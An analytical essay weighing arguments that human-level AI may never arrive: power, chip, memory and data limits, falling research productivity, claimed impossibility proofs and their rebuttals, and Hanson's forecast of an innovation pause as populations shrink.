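AI computing uses tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as the state of New York, according to a July 2026 guide listed among Epoch AI's *AI data centers* pages. The world generates about 3,400 gigawatts on average. If AI used 30 gigawatts today and doubled its use every year, it would need all the world's present electricity in a little under seven years. OpenAI's data centres have been growing faster than that, from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025.

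This growth will have to slow by the early 2030s, but the limits on electricity are a weak reason to think human-level AI will never be reached. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and large American power plants have taken two to six. These construction times only cause delays, since power companies can keep building after the growth rate falls.

Estimates of how many processors the world could make give a similar date. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a 2024 report, estimated that by 2030 the world could have enough chips for a single training run of 9 × 10²⁹ operations, with a range from 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰. The largest run in Epoch AI's records, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶. If training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would reach the bottom of the range in late 2028, the central estimate around 2030 and the top in 2031. The top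 of the range is 50 times the bottom, but growth at that rate would cover the difference in about two and a half years, so even a large error in the estimate would change the date only slightly.

Memory chips are scarce too. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies, quoted in New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026), say the market has shrunk to three suppliers, who can now charge unprecedented prices. If a new memory plant takes as long as the processor plants in Epoch AI's table, projects that start now could relieve the shortage around 2030 or 2031. Until then, high memory prices mean each dollar buys less compute.

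### Running out of text

Language models learn from tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, training takes about six operations per active parameter (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network). If developers keep the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, the data they need grows with the square root of compute. Fivefold yearly growth in compute therefore requires about 2.2 times as many tokens each year. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion words, and in a 2024 report Epoch AI expected it to grow by only 50% by 2030.

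*Slowdown After 2028* argues that text will run out sooner than people used to think, because newer models use only part of their network for each token and may do best with about 240 tokens per active parameter, compared with 20 under an older rule. At that ratio, a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ operations would need 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, contained about 240 trillion before 2023, much of it junk. Developers can repeat the same text up to about five times with little loss, but at the current growth rate a model would need the equivalent of five copies of Common Crawl less than a year and a half later. Epoch AI projects, according to Longterm Wiki, that developers will use up the stock of high-quality text, about 300 trillion tokens, between 2026 and 2032.

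Images, audio and video might triple the supply of training data. Models can also produce more by solving problems whose answers a computer can check, and developers train the next model on the correct solutions. This works well for mathematics and programming but is much harder to apply to work that nobody can assess quickly, such as running a business.

A shortage of text is a problem for the present training method. A person grows up on perhaps a few hundred million words, about a millionth of what is on the web, so human-level ability can't require more text than exists. To conclude from a data shortage that human-level AI will never be reached, a sceptic would have to argue that nobody will find a method that learns from experience about as efficiently as a person does.

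### How much progress would slow

In February 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord wrote in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". Part of his reasoning was that companies had been able to expand reinforcement learning quickly because they started small. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Ord thought companies had room for about one more tenfold increase before it used as much compute as the initial training on text, and then perhaps another. He also thought benchmarks overstated recent progress, because reinforcement learning mostly improves skills that are easy to score.

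His other reason is that adding compute improves accuracy very little. He told 80,000 Hours that halving a model's remaining error takes a million times as much compute. Developers have managed one such halving. Two more would take a trillion times as much compute, and he doubts that anyone could achieve that.

*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that progress would stay fast even if investment stopped growing relative to the economy. Algorithms improve about threefold a year and hardware about 1.4-fold, so effective compute would still grow 4.2-fold a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years. Better software can get more work out of the same chips. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

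The weakness of this reply is that researchers need compute to find better algorithms, since they test their ideas in large experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models compute as the only input to algorithmic research, with algorithms improving in the long run at a rate proportional to the growth of that compute. On this assumption, if compute growth fell from 5-fold to 1.4-fold a year, algorithmic progress would fall from 3-fold to about 1.3-fold a year. Effective compute would then take about four years to grow tenfold, rather than the 1.6 years it would take if algorithmic progress stayed at 3-fold.

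Whitfill and colleagues apply their model to the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR: the length of task, timed by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI agent completes half the time. Their main equation is:

growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

If compute growth halves, so does growth in the horizon, the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Using OpenAI's own spending projections, the researchers forecast that agents would manage month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years. They checked the relationship by comparing models of different sizes within two families, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation. Performance levelled off slightly among the largest models, and the researchers don't regard the test as decisive.

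Their model also assumes that AI researchers can't speed up progress without more compute, so it may be too pessimistic. Even so, it can't predict a ceiling on the horizon while compute keeps growing, because the horizon rises as a power of compute. Slower growth in compute only delays each milestone.

### When AI helps with the research

Todd's second way to avoid the slowdown was for AI to do the research. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models this feedback alongside a physical limit. Capability runs from 0 today to 1, the most that the current research paradigm can deliver. Without feedback, the rate of progress is proportional to (1 − capability)², so progress slows as capability nears the limit. Burtsev places AGI at 0.5 and sets the speed so that it arrives in 2050, roughly in line with expert surveys. Feedback then multiplies the rate of progress,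 which brings AGI forward to about 2039 in a weak version and 2030 in the strongest.

These dates assume enough hardware. Burtsev therefore adds a quantity called headroom, which is the compute available when the software is ready for AGI divided by the compute that AGI needs. With a headroom of 8, hardware never runs short. With a headroom of 2, it runs short only after AGI is reached, and with 0.75, it runs short before then and delays AGI.

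Burtsev says these values are scenario assumptions, not estimates. Compute in the model grows about 28% a year, so it makes up the missing quarter in about 14 months. At that rate, even a thousandfold shortage would last only about 28 years. In this model, limited physical capacity delays AGI and would prevent it only if compute stopped growing before it reached the required level.

Whether AGI ever arrives could depend on its position on the capability scale. In the model without feedback, reaching AGI takes 24 years if it is at 0.5, 216 years at 0.9 and almost 2,400 years at 0.99. If it is at 1 or above, it never arrives, because capability approaches 1 without reaching it. Burtsev doesn't claim that 1 is a permanent ceiling, since a new architecture or theory could raise it.

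### When a slowdown becomes "never"

An illustrative calculation shows how much depends on growth after the slowdown. Suppose effective compute grows 15-fold a year for four years from the start of 2026 (5-fold from training compute and 3-fold from algorithms), then 2.1-fold a year (1.4-fold from better hardware and 1.5-fold from algorithms). The first four years add 4.7 orders of magnitude, and each later year adds 0.32. Nobody knows how large the gap to human-level AI is, or whether effective compute alone would close it, so the table covers three possible gap sizes.

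| Gap in orders of magnitude | Growth stays 15-fold | Growth slows to 2.1-fold in 2030 | Growth slows in 2030, then later gains shrink 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2031 | 2034 | 2035 |
| 8 | 2033 | 2040 | never |
| 12 | 2036 | 2053 | never |

In the last column, each year after the first slow one adds only 90% as many orders of magnitude as the year before. The gains from the slow years, 0.32 + 0.29 + 0.26 and so on, can't total more than 0.32 ÷ 0.1, or about 3.2. Adding the first four years gives a ceiling of about 7.9 orders. A gap of 6 closes only a year later than it would with steady growth, but a gap of 8 never closes, because it is slightly above the ceiling.

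How fast the gains shrink matters as much as the size of the gap. With a gap of 12, human-level AI would still arrive eventually if the later gains shrank by less than about 4.4% a year. It would also arrive if the gains fell to a half, then a third, then a quarter of the first slow year's gain, and so on, but that would take nearly four billion years, which a forecaster could reasonably treat as never.

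The limits on inputs make a slowdown around 2030 plausible, and without help from AI researchers, fivefold growth in compute seems unlikely to last much beyond that. We can't infer from these limits how quickly later gains would fade. Spending could still grow with the economy, but at 3% a year that adds one order of magnitude every 78 years. Closing the last 7.3 orders of magnitude of a 12-order gap through spending alone would require an economy about twenty million times larger. Better chips and algorithms would have to close most of that remaining gap, and human-level AI would stay out of reach only if those gains faded first.

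## Missing ideas and the falling productivity of research

Better chips and better algorithms both depend on people having new ideas. Some sceptics think a lack of ideas is already the obstacle. They argue that a company with unlimited chips and electricity still couldn't build human-level AI, because nobody knows how, and that each discovery makes the next one harder. Others claim to have shown mathematically that the attempt must fail.

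### Allen's complexity brake

In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves argued against Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity by 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks their argument into steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and engineers could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, by copying a brain, or by creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all three unlikely by 2045. He argued that neuroscientists had barely begun to explain human cognition. Copying a brain would take much of the same knowledge, since even with a good scan, engineers would still have to work out how each part behaves. AI researchers seemed far from creating an equivalent, and their progress wasn't accelerating.

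Allen and Greaves called this problem the complexity brake. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that the closer people look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons, so the brain gets harder to understand as they learn more. Big discoveries also come irregularly. For example, nobody could have predicted when scientists would find that adult brains rewire themselves.

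AI Impacts objects that Allen describes the pace of progress without giving numbers. Without some measure of how much work remains and how fast researchers are doing it, nobody can tell whether progress is too slow to reach human-level AI by a particular date. It is even harder to conclude from his argument that human-level AI will never be reached, and Allen didn't try to.

The complexity brake also applies mainly to people who need to understand the brain, and AI engineers may not need to. Since 2011 they have trained language models to hold conversations and write programs without a detailed theory of how people do either, and they only partly understand how the models do it. Allen may still be right that progress in algorithms gets harder, but the difficulty of neuroscience is weak evidence for that.

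### Brooks and the unknown technology

Brooks, whose comparison with aeroplanes and the Moon appeared earlier, says that in surveys of experts he usually predicts a wait for human-level AI ten or twenty times longer than the second most pessimistic person does. If that person said 50 years, Brooks would say 500 to 1,000. He admits that he held this belief first and looked for an analogy afterwards.

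His main point, which doesn't depend on the analogy, is that people can't estimate how hard a technology will be to develop unless they know roughly what it is. Two hundred years ago, he says, nobody could have argued convincingly either way about whether chemical rockets would reach the Moon, because nobody knew how the energy in chemical reactions compared with the energy needed to escape the Earth's gravity. Human-level AI may be in the same position. If it needs a principle that nobody has thought of, the progress of current systems is the wrong basis for a forecast.

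This is as good a reason to distrust "never" as to distrust a precise date. Someone in 1820 who declared the Moon permanently out of reach would have had no better grounds than someone who promised a landing by 1900. Brooks's own multiple of ten or twenty is hard to justify on this view, since someone who can't estimate the difficulty can't know that it is ten times what others think.

A reader who commented under the essay questioned whether reaching human-level AI is all or nothing, like a trip to the Moon, since there are many useful systems between current AI and human-level AI. The reader preferred a comparison with organic chemistry. People once thought that only a vital force could make the molecules of living things, but chemists went on to make more and more complicated ones. If intelligence can also be built up in parts, engineers can get some of it working before they have discovered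 everything.

### Measuring research productivity

Allen's complexity brake has a measurable counterpart in economics. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of people working to improve it:

research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers. This corrects for rising salaries and gives less weight to less talented researchers, provided they earn less. If ideas were as easy to find as ever, a constant number of researchers would produce the same percentage improvement every year.

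Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This corresponds to continuous growth of about 35% a year, which they treat as constant from 1971 to 2014. Over the same period, research effort at more than 40 chip companies and equipment makers rose 18-fold. Research productivity, which is the growth rate divided by research effort, therefore fell by a factor of 18. It fell by 6.8% a year on average, halving about every ten years.

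Research productivity falls on every measure, but the size of the fall depends on which research spending is counted. The narrowest industry-wide measure, which includes only the share of research that seems relevant to chips, gives an eightfold fall. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold fall, but Intel did less than half a percent of the industry's research in 1971, so much of that figure reflects the growth of one company.

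| Technology | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| US economy as a whole | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |
| Survival of all cancers | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Survival of breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 16-fold | 23-fold |
| Deaths from heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |

In the medical rows, effort is measured by the number of publications on clinical trials, and results by years of life saved. These rows are less certain than the others. If all publications count as effort, productivity for cancer as a whole falls by a factor of only 1.2. Productivity for cancer also rose until the mid-1980s and then fell, so a field can get easier for a while.

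Kurzweil replies that a new technology takes over whenever an old one levels off. If that were enough to keep ideas equally easy to find, research productivity would fall within each technology but hold steady across the economy. Bloom and colleagues find that it fell across the economy too, by about 5% a year, as shown in the row for the whole economy. New technologies kept arriving, and growth stayed fairly steady for most of the century, but sustaining that growth took a much larger research effort.

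"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" counts an idea as something that improves a technology by a certain percentage, and it says a more accurate title would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. In absolute terms, chip researchers have become far more productive. Transistor density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014 while research effort rose 18-fold, so each unit of effort in 2014 added more than 150,000 times as many transistors to a chip as in 1971. Percentages are probably the better measure for AI, though, because its abilities have tended to improve by roughly equal steps each time compute grows by the same factor.

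### Why progress slows without stopping

Falling productivity hasn't stopped Moore's law, because companies have hired more researchers, but they can't do that forever. Suppose that research effort stayed fixed from now on and productivity kept falling with each improvement as it has in the past. Productivity fell 18-fold over about 21.5 doublings of chip density, so each doubling took about 14% more effort than the one before.

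With fixed effort, the growth rate would then fall to a half of its present value after about 15 years, a third after 30 and a quarter after 45. The total number of further doublings after *t* years would be:

doublings ≈ 5.2 × log₂(1 + 0.067*t*)

| Years from now | Doublings if effort keeps rising 6.8% a year | Doublings if effort stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 3.8 |
| 50 | 25 | 11 |
| 100 | 50 | 15 |
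| 1,000 | 500 | 31 |

The right-hand column grows very slowly, but it has no ceiling, because the gains shrink to a half, a third, a quarter and so on. The formula leaves out physical limits, and no chip will go through 500 doublings. But the claim that a physical limit will stop progress needs its own argument, because the fall in productivity doesn't establish such a limit.

Productivity also falls in this calculation as researchers make progress, not simply as time passes. Bloom and colleagues suggest that it fell so steeply for chips because the industry expanded its research so quickly and used up the easier ideas sooner. If so, a smaller effort would reach the harder ideas later, and projecting a 6.8% annual fall into a period of fixed effort would be too pessimistic.

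If research effort instead fell by 1% a year forever, all future research would add up to only a hundred years of work at the present level, and chip density would double only about 15 more times. Falling productivity could therefore help keep human-level AI permanently out of reach if the number of researchers kept shrinking. This effect of having fewer researchers is why economists have studied what a shrinking population does to growth.

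### Thorstad on rapid self-improvement

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad uses the same evidence to question a different prediction, that AI systems will quickly make themselves far more intelligent than people. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish are caught first, and the ones that remain are deeper and warier. American regulators approved over forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s.

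One reply is that AI systems doing research might not tire or forget, and could know every field at once. Thorstad grants that this might help a little, because part of the difficulty for people is the time it takes to learn what others have discovered. But he thinks research gets harder mainly because the easy discoveries are made first, whether people or machines are making them.

Thorstad applies this to Chalmers's argument that a more intelligent system could design a proportionately better successor. Chalmers's example was Alan Turing, whose design talent was only somewhat greater than an average person's but led to the computer. Thorstad answers that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when most of the easy discoveries were still available, so it can't show that the returns will stay as high through many rounds of improvement.

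This part of Thorstad's argument seems right, but it barely supports the claim that human-level AI will never arrive. He says that diminishing returns may not matter much for research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, and he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. A small fall in productivity matters most when it compounds over many rounds. Someone could agree with everything he says about superintelligence and still expect human-level AI within a few decades.

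### The proof that learning is intractable

The arguments so far concern how long the research will take. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to prove that engineers cannot feasibly build human-like AI by learning from data. The paper accepts that human thought is a form of computation, so it doesn't rule out a thinking machine in principle. Its claim is that finding the right program is computationally intractable, because the work grows so fast with the complexity of the situations the program must handle that no realistic amount of computing would be enough. For example, if the number of steps a method takes doubles with each bit added to the description of a situation, it needs about a million steps for 20 bits and about 10³⁰ for 100 bits.

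They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has every advantage. Her data contain no errors, she can use any learning method that anyone ever invents, and a suitable program is certain to exist. She doesn't even need to succeed often, and her program only has to choose behaviour that a human might show slightly more often than it would by chance. The argument that she still fails goes like this:

1. Human behaviour can be described as pairs of situations and responses, and the engineer can draw as many samples of these pairs as she has time for.
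2. To build human-like AI by learning, she has to use the samples to find a program, no larger than her computer can store, that does noticeably better than chance on new situations.
3. Computer scientists already know of an intractable problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. It consists of a set of examples labelled 0 or 1, together with a promise that either some small program predicts every label or no small program does appreciably better than guessing. The task is to say which.
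4. Anyone with a fast method of learning human behaviour could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly.
5. Therefore no fast method of learning human behaviour exists.

The fourth step, the main one, is to run the learning method on the labelled examples several times, test each resulting program on fresh examples and keep the best one. A pattern must exist if that program beats chance, and probably doesn't otherwise. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, so the learning method can't be fast. His proof assumes, as is usual in this field, that a large family of hard problems has no fast general solution, which nearly all computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

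van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys". The systems may look human in casual tests but will differ from people in an enormous number of situations. They extend the result to capacities such as language and perception, and they reject building the parts separately, because someone who could put the parts together quickly would have a fast method for the whole.

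### Does the proof apply to people?

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thinks the fourth step fails. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow almost any pattern that a reasonably fast program could generate. Human behaviour is much more restricted. A chess player's moves follow the rules of chess, and photographs have edges, surfaces and objects. A method that learns human behaviour may rely on this structure and fail completely on examples from Perfect-vs-Chance that lack it. In that case the method can't be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and no contradiction follows.

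He shows that the proof is flawed by replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would also imply that learning to label those photographs is intractable, but a neural network did this successfully in 2012. The proof would even imply that it is intractable to learn to tell dark pictures from bright ones, which is trivial.

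On this reading, van Rooij and colleagues have proved that no fast method learns every pattern. Computer scientists have known something similar since the 1980s. It doesn't follow that human behaviour is unlearnable, just as a particular puzzle can be easy even if it belongs to a family that contains hard ones.

This objection seems decisive against the proof as published. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that human-level AI is feasible, however, and he considers how somemight repair the argument. They would first need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour. They would also have to account for inductive biases, the built-in preferences that every learning method has for some patterns over others. The networks that first did well on ImageNet, for example, had a bias that suited images. Nobody has proved that there is no good bias for human-level AI, though one may exist without anyone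 ever finding it.

Another possible repair is to find some part of human behaviour that is unlearnable. People can carry out algorithms with pen and paper, and some algorithms scramble information so thoroughly that nobody could work out the rule from the results. But learning is easier if the data include the intermediate steps, and easier still if they include the algorithm itself. If someone encrypts a message with a secret key, neither a machine nor another person can predict the result without the key, so human-level AI wouldn't need to either.

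Children also pose a problem for the proof. They learn to behave like humans after a few years of experience, so this learning must be feasible for a system that starts with what a child inherits. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that engineers may never find the starting point that evolution found, but that is again a claim about difficulty, which the theorem doesn't measure. Brain emulation would also avoid the problem as they define it, because a scan provides information about the brain itself, not only samples of its behavior.

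### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complexity

Landgrebe and Smith, who deny that anyone can obtain an adequate model of a human being, set out their premises most clearly in their earlier book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport examines it closely. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

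1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. For mathematical reasons, nobody can make such a model of a complex system.
5. Therefore human-level AI is impossible.

A complex system, in their sense, is non-ergodic, and its behavior depends on much more than its last few states. They argue that even an approximate model of such a system fails because its errors grow exponentially.

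Rapaport grants that the brain is a complex system but disputes the other premises. He distinguishes emulating a process, which means reproducing how it works in detail, from simulating it, which only requires the same results and is what most AI researchers want. He also argues that there is no generic human brain to emulate. Human abilities vary, and a machine would only have to fall within their range.

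Rapaport's second objection is that Landgrebe and Smith show at most that no *known* mathematics can model a complex system. To establish that no mathematics ever could, they would need something like Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. They cite that proof as an example of mathematical impossibility but don't supply a comparable proof of their own. In the book they accept that mathematicians will discover new kinds of models, but they say that leaders in the field have ruled out a sufficiently large revolution, citing the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport answers that earlier people couldn't have imagined calculus either, and that even great physicists can be wrong about what their successors will invent.

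Rapaport also asks why the model has to be so accurate. Landgrebe and Smith write that "inexact predictions are insufficient" for a machine that replaces people in complex environments. But people make inexact predictions all the time. They drive cars without being able to prove they won't crash, and a machine that crashed less often would be an improvement. People have to act on a simplified picture of the world, and Rapaport thinks leaving most things out may be necessary for thinking at all.

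Landgrebe and Smith come closest to a mathematical argument with their point about growing errors, but they conflate predicting what a system will do with producing similar behavior. A computer model of the weather soon diverges from the real weather because tiny errors grow, but it still produces storms and fronts that behave like real ones. Similarly, a machine might be unable to predict what a particular woman will say next Thursday and still hold a conversation as well as she does. Exponential error growth rules out only the prediction, not the conversational ability that human-level AI needs.

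Language provides a test of the argument. Landgrebe and Smith's book said it was impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network that could respond appropriately to any conversation taken as a whole. Rapaport said in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably does this already, though he distinguishes processing language from understanding it. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that they meant every conversation, and that language models still make mistakes people wouldn't. But their premises imply that an inadequate model should have failed much earlier than these models did.

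Their remaining argument is that nobody has a theory of the mind that an engineer could work from, and nobody can guarantee that there will be one. Rapaport accepts much of this. The argument supports the view that the difficulty of building human-level AI is unknown, which is also Brooks's conclusion.

### How fast algorithms improve

If ideas are the missing part, improvement in algorithms measures progress more directly than growth in data centres. Todd assumed a threefold gain each year, but estimates vary widely. Researchers at Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that better algorithms had made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, a gain of about 2.5 times a year. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tested important innovations separately on small models. Even after allowing for innovations they hadn't tested, they could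 account for a gain of less than a hundredfold, or at most about 1.5 times a year.

They attribute most of the difference to a single change, the switch from an older kind of network to the transformer. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, from modest in a small experiment to huge in a large one. Including this raises their total to nearly 7,000-fold.

This finding gives sceptics some support. If one invention produced most of the progress since 2012, the record isn't a smooth trend that forecasters can safely extend, and the next invention of that size might take a year or a century. Part of the measured progress also came from using larger computers, which increased the transformer's advantage, so progress would slow if compute grew more slowly. However, researchers found the transformer without a theory of the mind and without knowing in advance that they needed it.

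A crude calculation suggests that ideas in AI are getting harder to find too. OpenAI's staff grew tenfold between 2021 and 2025. If that growth was typical of research effort in the field, and algorithms improved threefold a year throughout, then research productivity fell tenfold in four years, and each doubling of efficiency took about 44% more effort than the last. For chips, the increase was 14% per doubling. Many of OpenAI's employees don't do research, and other companies grew at different rates, so the true figure for AI could be much lower.

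### Whether AI can supply the researchers

The number of human researchers can't keep growing tenfold every four years, but AI systems might supply the extra effort. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes further research harder, but it also adds to the research effort by making AI researchers better or cheaper to run. Whether progress speeds up depends on which effect is larger. If research needs 44% more effort after each doubling and the doubling supplies 60% more, progress accelerates by itself. If the doubling supplies only 20% more, AI helps but progress still slows.

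If efficiency doubled and AI did all the research, the same chips could run twice as many AI researchers, which is 100% more effort and well above either figure. But people still do part of the work, and experiments still take time and compute. Thorstad points out that if nine-tenths of a process can be made faster but the rest can't, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. A one-off tenfold increase in research effort would be valuable, but it wouldn't sustain itself. With research getting 44% harder at each doubling, progress would fall back to its earlier pace after a little over six doublings, or after about 17 if research got only 14% harder each time.

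It is hard to measure how much AI contributes today, and its users aren't always good judges. In a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. AI systems have improved greatly since then, so the trial is a poor guide to how useful they are now, but it is a reason to be careful with AI companies' own estimates of how much their systems speed up research.

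Self-sustaining feedback would bring human-level AI much sooner, but researchers could still develop it without that feedback. For human-level AI never to arrive, the research effort would have to dwindle or end, or the necessary ideas would have to be impossible to find.

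## A shrinking population and the end of innovation

Progress has depended on a growing number of researchers, because each improvement tends to take more work than the last. But birth rates are falling in most countries, and the world's population will probably start to shrink this century. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argues that this population decline will shrink the economy and stop innovation for centuries, possibly before anyone has built human-level AI.

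### Hanson's innovation pause

In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson assumes that the rate of innovation is roughly proportional to the size of the world economy. He doesn't expect policy to change this, because firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation locally without much success. The world economy has doubled about every 24 years since 1980. Once the population falls, he expects the economy to shrink too and innovation to "grind to a halt" until well after birth rates recover, plausibly many centuries later. Cheap human-level AI could prevent this pause by replacing the missing people, but only if it arrived before the decline had gone too far.

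To estimate how much innovation is left, Hanson assumes that the economy grows exponentially until some date and then shrinks exponentially forever. Its total output during the decline is therefore finite, and he asks how long a growing economy that started at the same size would take to produce as much.

Let output be 1 a year at the switch from growth to decline. If a growing economy doubles every D years and a shrinking one halves every H years, their totals are:

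growing economy over T years: (D ÷ ln 2) × (2^(T/D) − 1)

shrinking economy over all time: H ÷ ln 2

Setting these equal and cancelling ln 2 gives 2^(T/D) = 1 + H/D, and therefore:

T = D × log₂(1 + H/D)

In Hanson's main case, D is 23.9 and H is 60, so T is 23.9 × log₂(3.51), or about 43 years. He guesses that the switch will come in about 30 years, for a total of 73 years' worth of innovation. Innovation would then never pass the level that a steadily growing world would have reached around 2097.

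| Children per woman | Halving time (years) | Innovation after the switch | Total, with the switch in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 30 | 28 years' worth | 58 years' worth |
| 1.48 | 60 | 43 years' worth | 73 years' worth |
| 1.68 | 120 | 62 years' worth | 92 years' worth |

The last row contains a small slip. For the first two halving times, Hanson assumes that a population needs 2.1 children per woman to stay level, but for the third he assumes 2.0. With 2.1 throughout, a fertility rate of 1.68 would halve the population in about 93 years, and the total would be 85.

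A more serious weakness is that he uses population as a proxy for the economy. If output per person keeps rising, the economy shrinks more slowly than the population, which he acknowledges may happen at first. Suppose ideas don't get harder to find, so growth in output per person is proportional to the number of people. A population that halves every 60 years would then produce about 87 years' worth of growth (60 ÷ ln 2) after the switch instead of 43, for a total of 117. Hanson expects corrections like this to make little difference to his conclusion that the world will get at most another century's worth of innovation, and maybe only half of that.

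### When the population will peak

Hanson's peak comes much earlier than the one the United Nations projects. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and to slip to 10.2 billion by 2100. Its *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the chance of a peak this century at 80%, up from about 30% a decade earlier. If the economy began shrinking in 2085 and then halved every 60 years, Hanson's formula would give about 102 years' worth of innovation, counting from 2026.

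Births have been falling faster than the UN expected, however. According to Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), the world's fertility rate fell from 2.6 children per woman in 2007 to 2.2 in 2025, and China already has 9.6 million fewer people than the UN projected in 2024. In the same projection, the UN put Turkey's births at about 1,046,000 in 2026, but the country recorded only 895,374 in 2025, according to Sözcü's *Doğum oranında Hindistan Çin'e fark attı*. Wood Mackenzie expected the UN to lower its projections in July 2026, but not as far as its low-fertility scenario.

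Hanson's date is close to the lower projections. In the UN's low-fertility scenario, the population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to 7.0 billion by 2100. RZN.info's *Axios* (2026), a Russian summary of an American news story, reports a similar estimate from the American Enterprise Institute of a peak of about 9 billion around 2056. But the population may then decline more slowly than Hanson assumes. A fall from 8.9 to 7.0 billion in 47 years corresponds to a halving time of about 136 years. With that halving time and a peak in 2053, his formula gives a little over 90 years' worth of innovation.

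A population can keep growing for decades after its fertility drops below the replacement level, because the large generations already born are still having children. The Population Reference Bureau counts 121 countries and territories with fertility at or below replacement, according to BAQ.KZ's *Әлем қартайып бара ма?*, and 58 of them should still have more people in 2050 than they do now.

If a few countries produce most new ideas, their populations matter more than the world total, and several of them are shrinking before the world total does. AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024) reports the UN's projection that China's population will fall from 1.4 billion in 2024 to 633 million in 2100. That is a halving time of about 66 years, close to Hanson's main case.

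### How far AI researchers thought they had come

If human-level AI needed only 30 years' worth of innovation, a pause after 73 years' worth would come too late to prevent it. Hanson thinks it needs much more, based on an informal poll. Between 2012 and 2017, he asked about 15 AI experts what share of the distance to human-level ability their own subfields had covered in the past twenty years.

AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the answers. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for reasoning by analogy, and Murray Shanahan said 10% for representing knowledge. Claire Cardie said 20% for language processing, one of the highest answers, and Aaron Dollar said under 1% for robotic grasping. Two experts said that constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions) was already past human level.

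A subfield that has covered 5% of the distance to human-level AI in 20 years would need 400 years in total at that rate, so it has 380 years left. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* did this calculation for each survey answer and found a median of 372 years, counting from 2020.

AI researchers who are asked directly when human-level AI will arrive tend to say in 40 or 50 years. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, Hanson explained why he trusts researchers more when they are asked about problems they have worked on themselves. People who think about a distant event in the abstract neglect the messy details, he said, but someone who has worked on the same hard problems for twenty years knows which obstacles remain. He also pointed out that researchers give much later dates for most people losing their jobs than for computers being able to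 do most things. He thought human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several.

Hanson's argument depends on both estimates. Human-level AI would still arrive, only late, if the work took centuries but the population held up, and it would arrive before innovation paused if the population collapsed but the work took only a few decades. Hanson estimates that 380 years' worth of work remains and that only 73 years' worth of innovation will happen before the pause, so human-level AI doesn't arrive by then.

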